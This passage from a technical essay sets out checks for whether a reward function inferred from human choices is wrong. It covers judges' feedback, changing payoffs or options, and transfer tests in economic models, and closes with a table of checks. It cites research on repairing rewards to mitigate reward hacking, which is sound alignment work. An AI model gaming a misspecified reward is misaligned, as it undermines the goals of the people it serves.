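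The length of training matters too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, new policies trained on repaired rewards were nearly optimal for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. But performance on glucose monitoring deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that bad behavior may come from the learning algorithm failing to find a good policy, rather than from a bad reward. A simple control is to compare how much of the inferred reward the planner and the person each collect. If the planner collects less than the person, it hasn't optimized the reward properly, and its behavior is poor evidence about the reward. If it collects more but judges still prefer the person's behavior, the reward is more likely to be the problem.

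Judges may also fail to identify what is wrong. Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to give a robot arm further demonstrations after it had learned from data that neglected one feature. The participants knew all four goals of the task. The quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.018 when they received no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot act on its current reward. It rose by 0.021 when they were first told which feature the robot was unsure about.

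Watching the robot was therefore no more helpful than no guidance. The explanation always named the right feature, and in that condition the method also gave the new demonstrations extra weight for that feature, so the gain didn't come from the explanation alone. Still, the result suggests asking judges about particular features, such as the distance from the laptop, as well as whether the behavior looks good.

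### Change the choices

The most direct check is to predict what people will do when the payoffs, options or dynamics change. The analyst freezes both the reward and the rationality model, finds a change for which rival explanations predict different choices, and records the predictions before observing what people do.

Suppose the phone company offers a long contract that saves 10 euros but has no cancellation fee or other unpleasant terms. The customer should still accept 62% of the time if the contract's length confuses them, but acceptance should rise to 88% if they had disliked the terms. If they did dislike the terms, about 18 offers would on average favor that explanation by odds of 20 to 1. This check works even if the cost of the terms was proportional to the saving, a case the planted-error test could not detect. But if the analyst refits β to the new offers, a value of 0.2 fits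 the 88% perfectly, and the reward still omits the terms.

Testing a model on a new sample of the same kinds of choices is no substitute for testing it in a new setting. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared economic models with flexible machine learning methods at predicting how much people would pay for simple lotteries. Within most groups of participants, the flexible methods predicted slightly better. The researchers then fitted both kinds of model on some groups and tested them on others, dividing each error by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted to the new group.

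For prospect theory, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. For a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, it ranged from 1.02 to 6.42. When Andrews and colleagues included only groups that had seen the same lotteries, the two methods' ranges were nearly identical. The flexible methods therefore did worse than prospect theory when the lotteries changed, but not when only the people did. These results concern prediction and don't show that prospect theory describes what people value.

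A failed prediction can have other causes. People's errors may change along with the payoffs, as in several of the experiments that rejected invariance. When the dynamics change, predictions can also fail because of an arbitrary choice of shaping or errors in estimating the reward. Hao and colleagues show that estimating the reward and then planning with it carries these estimation errors directly into the new environment. Solving for both environments together removes the leading effect of one kind of error, and their tests in a sepsis simulator support this. Their method assumes that the original expert follows the softmax rule exactly.

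Success isn't conclusive either, since the best predictor in Shah and colleagues' study passed a test of this kind with an almost worthless reward.

### Which check to use

No check covers every case. Planting each of the errors below in simulated data can show how often the suggested checks would catch it.

| What hides the wrong reward | Checks that can expose it | What can miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
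| One low β for all choices | Search for features that predict the surprising choices | Refitting, if no recorded feature can change the ranking |
| Noise that follows a recorded feature left out of the reward | Search the noise, then change that feature | New data from the same situations |
| Noise that follows an unrecorded feature | Ask people about the planner's behavior; change the options | A search through the recorded features |
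| A bias that stands in for a value | Refit with a rival bias; change the payoffs | Judges who also believe in the bias |
| A planner that works only with its own reward | Use an independent planner | New dynamics with the original planner frozen |
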